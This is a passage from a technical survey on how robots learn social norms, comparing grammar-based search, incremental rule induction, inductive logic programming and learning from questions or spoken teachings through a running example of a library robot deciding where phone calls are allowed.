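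The method adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next one would not improve the fit by more than a set threshold. It added more false constraints when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the fit looked excellent but many of the constraints were false. The method also inferred an obstacle on the floor from the paths of 16 volunteers, along with three false constraints.

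The main limitation for norm learning is that people avoid what is impossible as well as what is forbidden, so an observer can't tell an obstacle from a norm just by watching them. Scobee and Sastry also assume that no demonstration violates the constraint, so one visitor phoning from the reading room would stop their method from finding N1.

### Observations the learner cannot describe

The learner can't score some observations at all. If the library opens a roof terrace and a visitor phones from there, neither N1 nor N2 defines a probability for "terrace". A robot that discards the call, or records it under the nearest place it knows, loses the evidence that its vocabulary is incomplete. It would do better to log observations it can't describe and seek new vocabulary when the same kind recurs.

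A missing context is harder to notice, because the robot can describe every call and still have no term for something that affects whether the call is acceptable. Suppose a librarian approves of one call from the desk and objects to another. If the robot describes both calls identically, it may be missing a distinction, such as whether an exam is taking place next door. The librarian may also have been inconsistent, so a single contradiction is weaker evidence than a repeated one.

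### Growing on a trigger or on a schedule

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a good example of growth on a trigger from outside norm learning. The program, released in August 2026, learns scientific mechanisms, such as the law that determines the rate of a chemical reaction.

The agent keeps a pool of candidate models, weights them by how well they explain the data, and chooses an experiment for which their predictions differ. It then computes the best current model's median relative error over the experiments so far. The agent asks a language model for new structures only if this median exceeds a threshold. It fits the new structures to all the data and scores them alongside the old ones. A cap limits how many times the pool can be expanded.

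Murphy tested the agent on 57 simulated reactions, of which nine followed laws on the starting list. After 15 observations, the agent with a growing list passed the accuracy test in 33 percentage points more runs than an agent restricted to the nine laws on the starting list. The gap was 40 points on the 48 reactions whose laws weren't listed, and both agents passed every run on the other nine. The agent with a growing list also asked the language model for up to 12 extra laws at the start, so the trigger doesn't account for all of the improvement.

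Murphy notes that using the median prevents one outlier from triggering growth but can also delay growth after a single informative failure. This could be a serious problem for norms. If a robot's list is right from Monday to Saturday and wrong on Sunday, most of its predictions are good and the median error may never reach the threshold. A norm learner should therefore run the check separately for each context it can distinguish, although this means more checks and more false alarms.

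Alternatively, the robot can search for new candidates on a schedule, for example after every 50 calls. If N2 is the true norm, a robot that searches whenever the last six calls all came from the lobby will start its first search after about eight calls on average, while the scheduled robot waits until the 50th. If N1 is the true norm, the trigger will cause six or seven needless searches in 1,000 calls, and the schedule will cause 20. The trigger does better in both cases, but only because it happens to match the pattern that N2 produces.

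Searching on a schedule doesn't depend on the learner's idea of what would be surprising, so it could find a norm about how loudly people talk on the phone even if the robot's only check concerned where they call from. A sensible compromise is to search promptly when a check fails and occasionally when none has. Murphy compared a growing list with a fixed one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trigger works better than a schedule.

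### Actions the learner does not know exist

All these checks use something the learner has observed. But a learner may also be unaware of an action that would have been useful or that a norm requires, and its observations may show no sign of this.

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies this problem for a decision-maker seeking rewards. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of sequential decisions, made up of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. In an MDP with unawareness, the decision-maker initially knows only some of the states and actions. It can perform only the actions it knows, plus "explore", which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action.

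D(*j*, *t*) is the probability of success, where *j* is the number of actions still to be found and *t* is the number of attempts to find one, including the current one. How D changes with *t* depends on the search. It rises for someone feeling for the power button on a phone, since each failure leaves less surface to check. It falls for someone looking for a proof that may not exist, and it stays constant for random trials.

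Halpern and colleagues proved that the decision-maker can learn to play near-optimally if the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … is infinite. Near-optimal play means eventually getting an average reward as close as we like to the best possible, with a probability as close as we like to 1. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, then in general no method can guarantee near-optimal play, even if the decision-maker knows how many actions there are and what the best reward is.

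The table shows why the sum matters by giving the probability that one hidden action remains undiscovered for three ways D(1, *t*) might behave.

| Chance of success on attempt *t* | Sum over all attempts | Still hidden after 20 attempts | Still hidden after 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | Infinite | 12% | Practically 0 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | Infinite | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | About 0.64 | 52.4% | 50.05% |

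In the last row, the probability that the action is still hidden after *t* attempts is (*t* + 2) ÷ (2(*t* + 1)), which never falls below one half. Exploring for longer hardly helps, because the chance of success shrinks too fast with each attempt.

An infinite sum can still grow too slowly for learning to be practical. If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, the decision-maker can learn in polynomial time, which computer scientists usually treat as feasible. If it grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm, learning can take exponential time.

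The theory also gives a rule for when to stop exploring. With at most *N* states and an allowed failure probability δ, the decision-maker explores each state until the sum reaches ln(4*N*/δ). For one state, with δ = 0.05 and a constant 10% chance of success per attempt, this takes 44 attempts. If a hidden action exists, the chance that all 44 miss it is about 1%.

These results are hard to apply to norms because the decision-maker has to know D in advance, and a robot entering a new community would have little basis for estimating it. The theory also leaves open what exploring consists of. If it means watching people, the robot will discover permitted actions much more easily than forbidden ones, which people seldom perform. If the robot tries unfamiliar actions itself, it might discover forbidden ones, but it could break norms by doing so. Asking seems better than either when someone is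 available to answer.

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, show how such help might work. Their learner starts out unaware of some actions and some of the variables that describe each state. An expert watches and gives advice only when enough time has passed since the last advice, the learner's recent results fall short of the best possible by more than a tolerance β (or the learner has taken too long to finish), and a better action was available. The expert then names that action, which may be new to the learner.

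The learner discovers missing variables through contradictions. For example, the expert may recommend one action on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday, in situations that the learner describes identically. The learner then asks which variable differed, and the expert names one. The learner also asks for a new variable when the variables it knows to affect the rewards cannot explain the rewards it has received.

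Innes and Lascarides proved that the learner's average shortfall eventually drops to β or less, provided that every variable affects the best behaviour. They tested the method on two standard problems. In the smaller one, where a robot fetches coffee, the learner began with one of the four actions and one of the six variables, and learned the best behaviour. The learner also converged on the best behaviour in the larger problem, a simulated factory with 14 actions, 14 variables and 774,144 combinations of state and action.

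When the expert was more tolerant, the coffee robot never learned that it could pick up an umbrella. It already performed well enough for the expert to stay silent, and the umbrella would have improved its performance only slightly. With a tolerant expert, a robot may therefore never learn about minor actions. Minor norms would probably be missed in the same way, since polite hosts often let a guest's small mistakes pass. The method also assumes an expert who knows the whole problem and is never wrong, but members of a community may disagree about its norms.

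### Telling a missing norm from its look-alikes

Even a correct alarm may have a cause other than a missing norm. The learner should check for three such causes before it adds anything to its list.

**More people ignore the norm than the learner assumed.** Suppose 60 calls include 10 from the reading room, 25 from the desk and 25 from the lobby. With a non-compliance rate of 10%, N1 predicts only two calls from the reading room, so the check fails. A rate of 50% would fit the counts exactly, so the robot could correct the rate instead of adding a norm. Changing the rate wouldn't explain the six lobby calls. Their probability under N1 is highest when the rate is zero, and even then it is only 0.5⁶, or 0.016.

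A robot can estimate the rate as it learns. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do something similar for a robot arm that learns what its user wants. The arm assumes that a person chooses input *u* with probability proportional to *e* raised to −βC(*u*), where C is the cost of *u* under a given hypothesis about the person's wishes. Here β is a measure of confidence, unrelated to the expert's tolerance above. It is 0 when the person appears to act at random, and it rises as they appear to follow the hypothesis more closely. The arm estimates β along with the wishes. If β is low under every hypothesis, none of them explains the person's behaviour well. This can happen when a person keeps pushing the arm towards the table but no hypothesis includes distance from the table.

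Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot arm may still mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise in the person's input, especially when it has many hypotheses. They suggest collecting much more, and more varied, input, because no single hypothesis will explain all the pushes, even though each push may fit one of them.

Looking for a pattern in the apparent violations can help reveal a missing norm. If visitors made 20 of their 60 calls in the evening, and all 10 reading-room calls were among those 20, the probability of that overlap arising by chance would be about 1 in 400,000. An evening exception to N1 would explain the timing, but general disregard for N1 wouldn't. The pattern would be weaker evidence if the robot found it only after trying hundreds of others.

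**The norm is hard to obey.** Suppose N2 is on the list, but visitors on the top floor often make phone calls there because the lobby is far away. The robot could wrongly conclude that N2 doesn't apply on that floor. If effort is the reason, compliance should fall gradually with distance from the lobby and improve when someone repairs the lift. If the top floor has an exception, compliance should drop abruptly at the stairs, and callers there shouldn't apologise or attract disapproval.

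Attempts to comply with a norm are also evidence that it exists. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count an obligation as violated if the agent misses the deadline, no matter how hard the agent tried. Their farmer who chased the cleaner but failed to catch him or her therefore counts as a violator, although the chase is good evidence that the farmer must pay. Their learner missed this obligation even though it accounted for action costs, which suggests that modelling costs isn't always enough.

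**The norm has changed.** Suppose the first 40 calls divide evenly between the desk and the lobby, as N1 predicts. The library then switches to N2, and the next ten calls all come from the lobby. Under N1, the probability of at least 30 lobby calls out of 50 is about 0.07, which may not trigger an alarm. The probability of the last ten calls alone is 0.0007. A learner should therefore check recent observations separately from the whole record.

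Scobee and Sastry detected their obstacle similarly, by first learning how people crossed the empty floor and then looking for changes in later walks.

If N2 had been in force all along, the early calls would have fitted N1 badly too, since few of them would have come from the desk. When a norm has been missing from the start, the whole record is relevant to identifying it, but when a norm has changed, the early calls are misleading. Even if N2 had been on the list from the beginning with the same starting odds as N1, it would need 62 lobby calls in a row after the switch to overtake N1. During that time, the robot might search for a new norm when it only needed to forget some of the old evidence, as a learner with Sarathy and colleagues' adjustable weights would do.

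## Generating candidates from a grammar or from counterexamples

Once a check has failed, the library robot needs new candidates to score. It can search its norm language for norms that fit the whole record, as Cranefield and Dhiman do. Or it can take the cases that its current norms don't fit and change those norms just enough to fit them, as rule induction does. The search works better when some people ignore the norm, while rule induction takes less computation and already works one case at a time.

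### A grammar that favours short norms

A grammar builds a norm through a series of choices. In a probabilistic grammar, each choice has a probability, and the product of these probabilities is the norm's prior. A small grammar for phone calls could work like this:

- Choose "no norm" with probability 0.5, "no calls in [place]" with probability 0.25, or "calls only in [place]" with probability 0.25.
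- Fill in the place, giving the reading room, the desk and the lobby 1/3 each.
- Stop with probability 0.8. Otherwise add one of four conditions (in the evening, at the weekend, during exams, in a group), each equally likely, and repeat this step.

N1 and N2 both have a prior of 0.25 × 1/3 × 0.8, or 1 in 15. "Calls only in the lobby in the evening" has a prior of 1 in 300, because each added condition divides the prior by 20. The evening version overtakes N2 only if it makes the observations more than 20 times as probable as N2 does. The grammar sets no limit on length, so a norm with ten conditions is possible but has a tiny prior.

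Cranefield and Dhiman's grammar for the world of blocks follows the same pattern. "No norm" has a prior of 0.5, short chains of conditions are more probable than long ones, and "any colour" is more probable than a particular colour. These priors also make redundant norms less probable. For example, one expression in their language combines an obligation that never applies to green triangles with a permission to put green triangles in zone 1. The permission changes nothing, so the obligation alone explains the behaviour equally well, and its higher prior makes it more probable.

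However, a norm's length depends on the grammar the designer chose. N2 is as short as N1 only because the library grammar includes the construction "calls only in". Without it, the robot would need two separate bans to express N2, and N2 would have a lower prior.

### How the search works

Cranefield and Dhiman search the grammar with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a probability distribution that is too complicated to calculate in full. They adapted it from earlier work on writing computer programs automatically. The search treats a norm as a tree, with the whole norm at the root and its parts as branches. It starts from a norm that the grammar generates at random and then repeats three steps:

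1. Pick a node of the tree at random, with equal probability for each.
2. Discard the part of the norm below that node and regrow it using the grammar's probabilities.
3. Move to the new norm with probability *r*, or with certainty if *r* is at least 1. Otherwise keep the old one.

The acceptance ratio *r* simplifies to

r = [p(observations | new norm) ÷ p(observations | old norm)] × (nodes in old norm ÷ nodes in new norm).

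The prior cancels out of this formula because the regrowing step has already applied it, by proposing probable norms more often than improbable ones.

Suppose the library robot has seen six lobby calls and its search is at N1, which has three nodes: the root (the norm as a whole), the place and the empty list of conditions. To reach N2, the search must pick the root, with probability 1/3, and then regrow N2, with probability 1/15, so it proposes N2 about once in 45 steps. N2 also has three nodes, and the calls are about 52 times as probable under N2 as under N1, so the search always accepts N2 when it is proposed. When the search proposes the reverse move, from N2 to N1, it accepts about one time in 52.

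If the resulting chain of norms runs for long enough, the share of time it spends at each norm approaches that norm's posterior probability. Here it would spend about 52 times as long at N2 as at N1, and about 64 times as long as at "no norm". Because the chain sometimes accepts a worse norm, it can leave a norm that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

Many norms in a rich language have no bearing on what the robot has seen. If all six calls came on weekdays, "no calls in the lobby at the weekend" predicts them exactly as well as no norm does. Each such norm is improbable, but there are so many that a chain can spend a long time among them. Cranefield and Dhiman therefore call a norm irrelevant if it explains the observations no better than having no norm, and multiply the prior of irrelevant norms by a factor α, which they set to 0.1. This divides the acceptance ratio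 by ten for a move from a relevant norm to an irrelevant one, and multiplies it by ten for the reverse move.

This makes sense for a learner that only has to explain one task. But a real norm can look irrelevant because the situation it covers hasn't come up yet, as with a rule about fire alarms. A robot that keeps learning would have to reassess which norms are relevant as new situations arise.

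### Results in the world of blocks

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm repeatedly cleared five blocks from a workspace. The norm was the obligation described earlier about the move after a red block goes into zone 1, with an exception for square blocks. Cranefield and Dhiman varied the non-compliance rate from 0 to 0.55 in steps of 0.05, gave the learner the rate, and ran three trials at each rate. Each trial used ten chains of 4,800 steps, starting from norms chosen to be very different. The first half of each chain was only a warm-up.

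When the learner adopted the norm that appeared most often in the remaining samples, its behavioural precision ranged from 0.77 to 0.98 across the non-compliance rates, and its recall ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. Neither fell steadily as non-compliance rose. Both were lowest at a rate of 0.35, while at 0.55, when most executions ignored the norm, precision was 0.82 and recall was 0.94.

A robot can easily obey this norm by accident, which makes these figures less impressive. If two of the five blocks were red, a robot that put blocks down at random would comply in at least 64% of its executions and have 100% recall, since it would rule nothing out. The experiment also covered only one true norm.

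A stricter test is whether the search found the norm itself. Up to a non-compliance rate of about 25%, the sampled norm with the highest posterior was the true one or an equivalent. At higher rates, the search found neither in some trials, and "no norm" sometimes had a higher posterior than the true norm. Where it did, a perfect search would have made the same mistake, because the evidence was too weak to overcome the prior.

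Cranefield and Dhiman also ran their search on the travel task from 2016, where the earlier learner had scored all 1,932 possible norms. With 1% violations, the search had a precision of 67.8%, about 3 points higher than scoring the full list, and a recall of 89.9%, about 6 points lower. The gap in precision is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 12 to 15 points. With 30% violations, the search was about 7% worse on precision and 5% worse on recall. The search is therefore slightly less accurate when a full list is feasible, but it also works in languages where no full list is possible.

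However, the chains did not converge. Cranefield and Dhiman measured convergence with a statistic called R̂ ("R-hat"), which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. To apply it to norms, they defined the distance between two norms by counting the subtrees they don't share. R̂ should fall towards 1 as chains get longer and come to explore the same norms, but it rose on average from 1.05 to 1.24 as the stretches of chain grew from 50 to 1,200 steps. This suggests that different chains were staying in different parts of the language.

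This matters a lot if the learner uses the frequencies as probabilities, but less if the search only has to supply candidates, because the learner can then calculate each candidate's prior and likelihood exactly and rank the candidates by those. Every chain could still miss a good norm.

### Searching while observations arrive

The search works on a batch, so the learner would have to start again if one more execution arrived. In the world of blocks, that would mean another 48,000 proposals, each scored against the full set of executions.

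The simplest remedy is a warm start, in which the learner keeps the norm at which each chain stopped, rescores it on the longer record and runs the chain for more steps. This takes little compute, but chains that were stuck in separate regions will probably stay there, so the learner should also start a few new ones.

A more principled option is to keep a collection of weighted samples. Saad, Patton and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery*, use one to find formulas for trends and seasonal patterns in data that arrive over time. Saad had also led the earlier work that Cranefield and Dhiman adapted. Translated to norms, their method has three steps:

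- **Reweight.** Multiply the weight of each sampled norm by the probability it gave to the new observation. For a lobby call, this is 0.933 for N2 and 0.483 for N1.
- **Resample.** If a few norms hold most of the weight, copy them in proportion to their weights, drop most of the others and make the weights equal again.
- **Rejuvenate.** Run a few Metropolis-Hastings steps from each sample, using all the observations so far.

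Only rejuvenation, not reweighting or resampling, can add a norm missing from the collection. If the library robot starts with 20 norms drawn from its grammar, there is a 25% chance that none of them is N2. Five rejuvenation steps for each of the 20 samples would have about an 89% chance of proposing N2 at least once, even if every sample were a three-node norm like N1. Rejuvenation uses the full record, so this learner can't discard its observations as an odds learner can.

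On several of eight time-series datasets, the earlier sampling method took 10 to 100 times as long as the weighted samples to forecast equally well. Saad and colleagues suggest that Cranefield and Dhiman's norm search, among other methods, might improve in the same way. The gain for norms could be smaller. In Saad and colleagues' models, the time per step grows with the cube of the number of observations, so a step on the first tenth of the data takes about a thousandth as long as a step on all of it. The time to score a norm is roughly proportional to the number of observations, so the same step would take a tenth as long. *Incremental Structure Discovery of Classification via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) extends the method to sorting cases into classes, which is closer to judging actions as permitted or forbidden, but it isn't about norms either.

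The search can also lose a norm when it tries to add an exception to it. If the grammar chooses at the root between a single norm and a norm with an exception, the search can add the exception only by regenerating the whole expression, and it will probably lose the norm it already had. Saad and colleagues had the same problem when adding a seasonal pattern to a trend. They solved it with one move that builds a larger expression around the existing one and another that removes the added part. A norm learner would benefit from both moves, since communities often have exceptions to their norms.

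### Learning rules from forbidden and allowed cases

Rule induction already works one case at a time. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, used it to teach a robot which objects it may pick up, collect or throw away. Their norms are all prohibitions with conditions, such as "forbid throwing away an object if anyone owns it", and the robot may do whatever no rule forbids. People teach it through particular cases ("don't throw this wallet away") or by stating a rule. Four procedures update the rules:

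- **A new forbidden case.** If no rule covers the case, the robot starts from an unconditional ban on the action. It adds conditions until the ban covers as few allowed cases as possible while still covering the new one.
- **A new allowed case.** For each rule that wrongly forbids the case, the robot looks for a narrower version that covers the new case but as few forbidden cases as possible. It then subtracts this version from the rule, which leaves an exception.
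- **A stated prohibition.** The robot narrows the rule if necessary to avoid cases that it knows are allowed, then adds it.
- **A stated permission.** The robot narrows the permission to avoid known forbidden cases, then subtracts it from every rule.

The robot uses a new or narrowed rule only if the rule's misclassification score is below a threshold. Merging the rule with the others removes any that have become redundant. The robot narrows stated rules because people leave out what they think is obvious. For example, someone who says "don't touch my stuff" may only mean while they are using it. The robot never broadens stated rules, because people seldom add details when they mean something more general.

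The library robot could learn about its own phone calls this way. Suppose the search picks the shortest rule that fits and avoids the word "not" where it can.

| What happens | The robot's rules afterwards |
|---|---|
| A librarian forbids a morning call in the reading room | No calls |
| A librarian allows a morning call in the lobby | No calls outside the lobby |
| A librarian allows an evening call in the reading room | No calls outside the lobby, except in the evening |
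| A librarian says "don't phone from the desk" | The same, plus no calls from the desk at any time |

After two cases, the robot has learned N2, although nobody has mentioned the desk. If the same two cases arrive in the opposite order, it does worse. The allowed call in the lobby comes first and changes nothing, because there is no rule to narrow. When the librarian then forbids the call in the reading room, a complete ban would wrongly forbid the lobby call too, so the robot adds the condition "in the reading room" and ends up with N1. It will keep phoning from the desk until someone corrects it. If a librarian then says "no calls outside the lobby", the robot adds that rule and drops N1 as redundant.

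In the third row, the robot concludes from a single case that all evening calls are fine, but the librarian may only have meant that the reading room was empty, or may have made a mistake.

Tan and colleagues add a safeguard against revising rules too readily. The robot learns new rules only when more than 10% of the permissions people have given it conflict with what its rules predict. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what. For example, if someone stops it from throwing away a mug it thought was unowned, it raises its estimate of the probability that the mug belongs to someone. The 10% rule is a simple trigger of the kind discussed in the previous section, and it shares the weakness of triggers based on overall error. With nine cases, one conflict exceeds the threshold, but with 100 the robot needs 11, so it may never learn a rare exception.

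### Experiments with owned blocks

Tan and colleagues tested the robot in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people each owned five blocks, and the other five had no owner. The robot had to learn three rules: not to throw away anything that someone owned, not to pick up anything belonging to the second person, and not to collect red blocks. The results below are averages over 100 trials. F1 combines precision and recall for the forbidden cases into one score, where 1 is best.

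| Share of cases the robot was told about | Accuracy, owners known | F1, owners known | Accuracy, owners uncertain | F1, owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.889 | 0.840 |
| Half | 0.945 | 0.875 | 0.842 | 0.724 |
| A quarter | 0.787 | 0.523 | 0.761 | 0.519 |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have an accuracy of 0.583 and an F1 of 0. When the owners were known and the robot had at least half of the cases, the rules it learned also meant much the same as the true ones. With fewer cases or uncertain owners, the learned rules often meant something quite different, because many different rules can fit a handful of cases.

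A second test measured mistakes during learning. The robot had to either collect all 20 blocks or throw them all away, except where a norm forbade it, and it received a correction after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes in each task. A robot that never learned would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away, so learning prevented about a quarter of the mistakes in collecting and more than half in throwing away.

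The experiments included uncertainty about ownership but no wrong answers from the teacher, so they don't show how the method handles inconsistent people. The robot can learn only norms about its own actions, and it can't learn them by watching others. Its language also can't express norms about time, such as returning what one borrows.

### Revising explicit norms with logic

Tan and colleagues' method belongs to the field of inductive logic programming. Cropper and Dumančić (2022) define this field in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* as machine learning that aims to find a set of logical rules that generalises training examples. Some programs in this field revise a whole set of norms together and search for the smallest change that fits every example.

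Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, count four kinds of edit: deleting a rule, adding an unconditional rule, adding a condition and deleting a condition. Suppose the library robot has N1 and learns that calls from the desk are also forbidden, while calls from the lobby are fine. It can either add a ban on calls and restrict it to the desk, or remove "in the reading room" from N1 and add "not in the lobby". Both revisions take two edits and give the same results for the reading room, the desk and the lobby, but only the second forbids calls from the new roof terrace. So there may be more than one smallest revision, and the examples may not determine which to choose.

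To find the smallest revision, the program marks every existing condition as deletable and gives every rule an empty slot for exceptions. Revising the norms then becomes an ordinary learning problem of finding which conditions to delete and which exceptions to add.

Their test case was a file-sharing community whose members, except VIPs, must share a block of data before downloading another. The written rules lacked the VIP exception and contained a typing error. From one example session, the program proposed the exception, but it deleted the whole condition containing the typing error instead of correcting it. The revised rules fitted the example but produced violations that the designer didn't want. After the designer described the expected outcome more fully, the program corrected the error and added a missing rule about misuse, in 23 seconds. Corapi and colleagues show that the revisions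 converge on the intended norms in the limit if the examples are correct and complete and the language can express those norms. The running time grows with the number of rules and errors, the length of the example sessions and the size of the language.

That program helped a designer before a system went into use. Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, moved revision to run time. In their simulation, agents explore rooms, and an agent that runs into a problem reports what it did, what happened and what it expected. A "synthesiser" agent takes up to seven time steps around the problem and searches for a revision. The other synthesisers vote on it, and a supervising program called the Oracle can reject it. The researchers ran each of four repairs eight times:

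| Repair | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Delete a pointless penalty for the first agent to enter a room | Succeeded in 6 of 8 runs |
| Add a missing rule that records who is in a room | Succeeded in 5 of 8 runs |
| Allow a room to exceed its capacity during a meeting | Succeeded in 8 of 8 runs |
| Make two repairs at once | Succeeded in 8 of 8 runs |

The failures occurred because each synthesiser has information only about the agents assigned to it. In three runs of the second repair, some searches never finished and the researchers had to stop the program by hand. In the third repair, some searches returned proposals to delete the capacity rule, which the Oracle rejected. To keep the searches manageable, the researchers also marked by hand which rules the program could revise.

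Morris-Martin and colleagues design norms that suit the agents, so their results don't show that the method can discover what a community already requires. The method could do so if the examples came from the community's judgments instead of the agents' wishes. The Oracle would then need to be replaced, because the community is the only authority on its existing norms.

Repeating the whole search for every new example is wasteful. *Search Space Expansion for Efficient Incremental Inductive Logic Programming from Streamed Data* (Law, Broda and Russo, 2022) avoids this with a program called IncrementalLAS. For each example, the program finds very specific rules that would explain it, then more general versions that could explain several examples at once. It keeps a relatively small set of rules that is certain to include the best solution. When new examples arrive, it reuses its earlier work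 and expands this set, so the list of candidates grows with rules generated from the examples.

The program scores a solution by its length plus a penalty for each example it fails to explain, and a lower score is better. It tolerates more noise when the penalty is lower. With a penalty of 10 points, an exception with up to nine conditions can lower the score by explaining a single stray case. With a penalty of 1 point, even a one-condition exception lowers the score only if it explains at least two cases.

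Law and colleagues split several datasets into ten sequential batches. In one, an agent learned the rules of a grid world from routes marked only as valid or invalid, without being told which move broke a rule. On the last batch, IncrementalLAS was more than five times faster than starting again, with practically the same average accuracy (0.965 against 0.963). It was also faster on the other datasets, although on one its running time still grew noticeably with each batch. IncrementalLAS is still tied to FastLAS, an active tool for which *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (2026) is a recent programmer's guide. But IncrementalLAS assumes that the correct rules don't change, which would be a problem in a library that revises its rules.

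An older program, OLED, processes each batch only once. It took 107 seconds on a video dataset that took IncrementalLAS 163 seconds, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, and in an earlier comparison it found less accurate rules than FastLAS. Keeping information about past examples seems worth the extra time for a norm learner, since people provide examples slowly.

### Choosing a method

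The main practical difference is the evidence that each method needs. Grammar search can learn from ordinary behaviour, while rule induction needs someone to say which actions are forbidden and which are allowed. They also differ in other ways:

| | Grammar search | Incremental rule induction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Thousands of proposals, each scored on the whole record | A short search for each case that the rules get wrong |
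| Noise | The likelihood allows for people who ignore the norm | One wrong case can create a lasting exception |
| Order of the evidence | Makes no difference in a batch | Can change which rules the robot learns |
| Change after one example | A new run may return a completely different norm | Usually affects one rule |

The table describes the kind of rule induction that Tan and colleagues use. Programs that look for the best overall set of rules depend less on order and can tolerate some noise, but they need more computation.

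A learner could combine the methods. When a librarian corrects the robot, the robot could edit the norm that failed and add the edited versions as candidates without adopting any yet. It could also run a grammar search occasionally to find norms that a few edits wouldn't reach. It could then use the odds formula to score all these candidates on the same observations, so that one mistaken librarian wouldn't create a permanent exception. However, it would lose some of rule induction's ability to learn quickly from a single correct answer.

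Even combined, these methods cannot learn a norm that depends on a concept missing from the robot's vocabulary. Suppose calls from the desk are fine except when an exam is taking place next door, and the robot has no word for exams. Grammar search will attribute the callers' silence during exams to chance or to something it can express, such as the time of day. Rule induction will look for any available condition that separates the forbidden calls from the allowed ones, and with only a few cases it may well find one, such as the colour of the caller's coat. The resulting rule will fit every case so far but give the wrong answer during the next exam. Tan and colleagues suggest extending their robot with methods for learning new actions and objects from spoken instruction, which would let a librarian supply the missing word.

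## Getting candidates from people and from language models

A librarian could tell the robot about the exam in one sentence. People can supply norms that a grammar search would take a long time to reach, and sometimes the missing words too. When nobody is available to ask, a language model can supply some of these instead, because it has learned from texts in which people describe many norms. Either source may be wrong, so the learner still has to score the candidates it gets.

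### Asking people

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) had a humanoid robot called Pepper learn norms by asking questions. They drove it to ten locations on a university campus, two for each of five categories (bathroom, classroom, library, office and kitchen). At each location Pepper filmed the scene, and a neural network turned the images into lists of numbers that are similar for similar scenes. Pepper kept averages of these lists for every category it knew. If a new scene was too far from all the averages, Pepper treated it as a new category and asked for its name. Pepper correctly identified four of the five locations from new categories and four of the five from known ones.

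Pepper then asked at most three yes-or-no questions about what was permissible there, since more might have annoyed people. It chose the actions to ask about at random from a list of six: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. Pepper's lists of contexts and norms grew as it moved around, with six more possible permissions for each new category. Its list of actions stayed the same, so it could discover kitchens and learn that loud talk is fine in them, but could never ask about phone calls.

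After a single answer, Pepper treated a new norm as certain, setting its uncertainty interval to [1, 1] for a "yes" and [0, 0] for a "no". The results suggest that this was unwise, because whenever Pepper asked about the same action in a second location of the same category, it got the opposite answer. We can infer this from the number of questions. Pepper could ask only 30, and it ended up with intervals for 24 of the 30 combinations of action and category. Six of these intervals lie between the two extremes, which takes at least two conflicting answers each, so the other 18 must each rest on one answer.

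The second answer also widened Pepper's interval, although the width is supposed to show how much evidence is missing. Pepper heard in one library that talking quietly was not permissible, which gave [0, 0], and then in another that it was, which gave [0, 0.5]. If Pepper had started from complete ignorance, [0, 1], and blended in each answer with a weight of one half, the interval would have moved to [0, 0.5] after the "no" and [0.5, 0.75] after the "yes".

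Conflicting answers may mean that people disagree, that someone made a mistake, or that the two libraries have different norms and "library" is too broad a category. Ayub and Wagner assume that every answer is correct, so their method cannot allow for mistakes.

With only three questions, it also matters which ones the robot asks. If the library robot is deciding between N1 and N2, it learns nothing by asking about the reading room, where both forbid calls, or the lobby, where both allow them. Asking about the desk would show which is true. In general, the robot should ask the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one expected to most reduce its uncertainty about which candidate is true.

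In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) tested this rule on a different problem, recovering a hidden computer program by asking for its output on chosen inputs. They measured information in bits, where an answer worth one bit halves the remaining possibilities. Questions chosen by the rule were guaranteed to yield between 0.70 and 0.99 bits on average, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 for questions chosen at random or for variety. The rule didn't make the final answers noticeably more accurate, but it reduced the number of questions needed to reach them.

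Questions like these only help the robot choose between candidates it already has. To find a new norm, it could ask a more open question, such as "Is there anywhere I shouldn't phone?" It would then have to understand a reply in ordinary language.

### Learning from what people say

Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, describe a program that turns such sentences into norms. For each norm it keeps a record with four slots:

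- the behaviour, such as eating
- the context, such as a bus
- the evaluation, which is obligatory, optional or forbidden
- the prevalence, which ranges from "continuously" to "never".

The last two slots separate what people should do from what they actually do, so the same record can hold both "You should not steal" and "people sometimes steal" without contradiction.

When someone says "do not eat on the bus", a parser first converts the sentence into logical statements. Hand-written rules then search these for an evaluation, a behaviour and a context. "Must", "should" and plain commands mark a behaviour as obligatory, "can" and "may" as optional, and "do not" as forbidden. Because the rules are written for human actions, they also resolve some ambiguities. In "you can run in the park", for example, they rule out the sense of "run" that applies to water. If a record with the same context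 and behaviour already exists, the program adds the sentence to it as evidence. Otherwise it creates a new record, so one sentence can add a norm to the list.

Each statement gives a weight of 0.9 to the evaluation it expresses and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, because no speaker is completely reliable. The program combines statements with Dempster's rule. It multiplies every weight from one statement by every weight from the other, discards the products that contradict each other, and scales up the rest so that they add to 1:

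combined weight of C = (sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all A and B that overlap in exactly C) ÷ (1 − K).

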